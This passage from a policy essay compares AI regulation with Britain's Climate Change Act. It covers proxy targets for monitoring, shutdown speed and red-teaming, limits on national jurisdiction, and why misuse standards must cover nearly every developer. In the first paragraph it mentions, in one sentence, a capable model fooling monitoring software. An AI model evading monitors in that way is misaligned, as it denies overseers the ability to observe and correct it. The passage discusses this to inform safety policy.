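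Some safeguards are easier to measure than the danger itself. A law could set a schedule of targets for the share of an AI agent's actions that a developer monitors, how quickly staff can shut a model down, or how many hours outside testers need to get past its defences. An adviser could recommend the targets and report on them, much as the Climate Change Committee tracks heat pumps and electric cars alongside emissions. Like any proxy, these measures can improve without reducing the danger. For example, a company could meet a monitoring target by checking every action with software that a capable model can fool.

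### One government and many companies

The Climate Change Act places its main duties on a single government, which answers to one parliament and one set of courts. The Act sets no emissions limits for individual sites such as steelworks, so ministers have to control those emissions through other laws, taxes and subsidies.

An AI law could begin the same way, by requiring a minister to set standards by certain dates, take public advice and ensure that developers comply. Britain could pass such a law now, and it would close some of the gaps in the table. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A British minister could bar them from selling a model in Britain, but would have little power over a model they trained and used only in their own countries, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face break-in.

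National laws can spread without a treaty. Heylings counts more than 60 countries that have adopted climate laws like Britain's. How much a partial group of countries or companies can achieve depends on the danger. In climate policy, a country that cuts its emissions reduces its own share of the harm even if others do nothing. Accidents inside AI companies are similar. If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers that to 7.8 per cent.

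Misuse is different, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If four developers refuse to provide help with a weapon but a fifth has an equally capable model that provides it, the attacker loses very little. A standard against misuse therefore has to cover nearly every developer whose model is capable enough to help, including developers in countries that have not passed the law.
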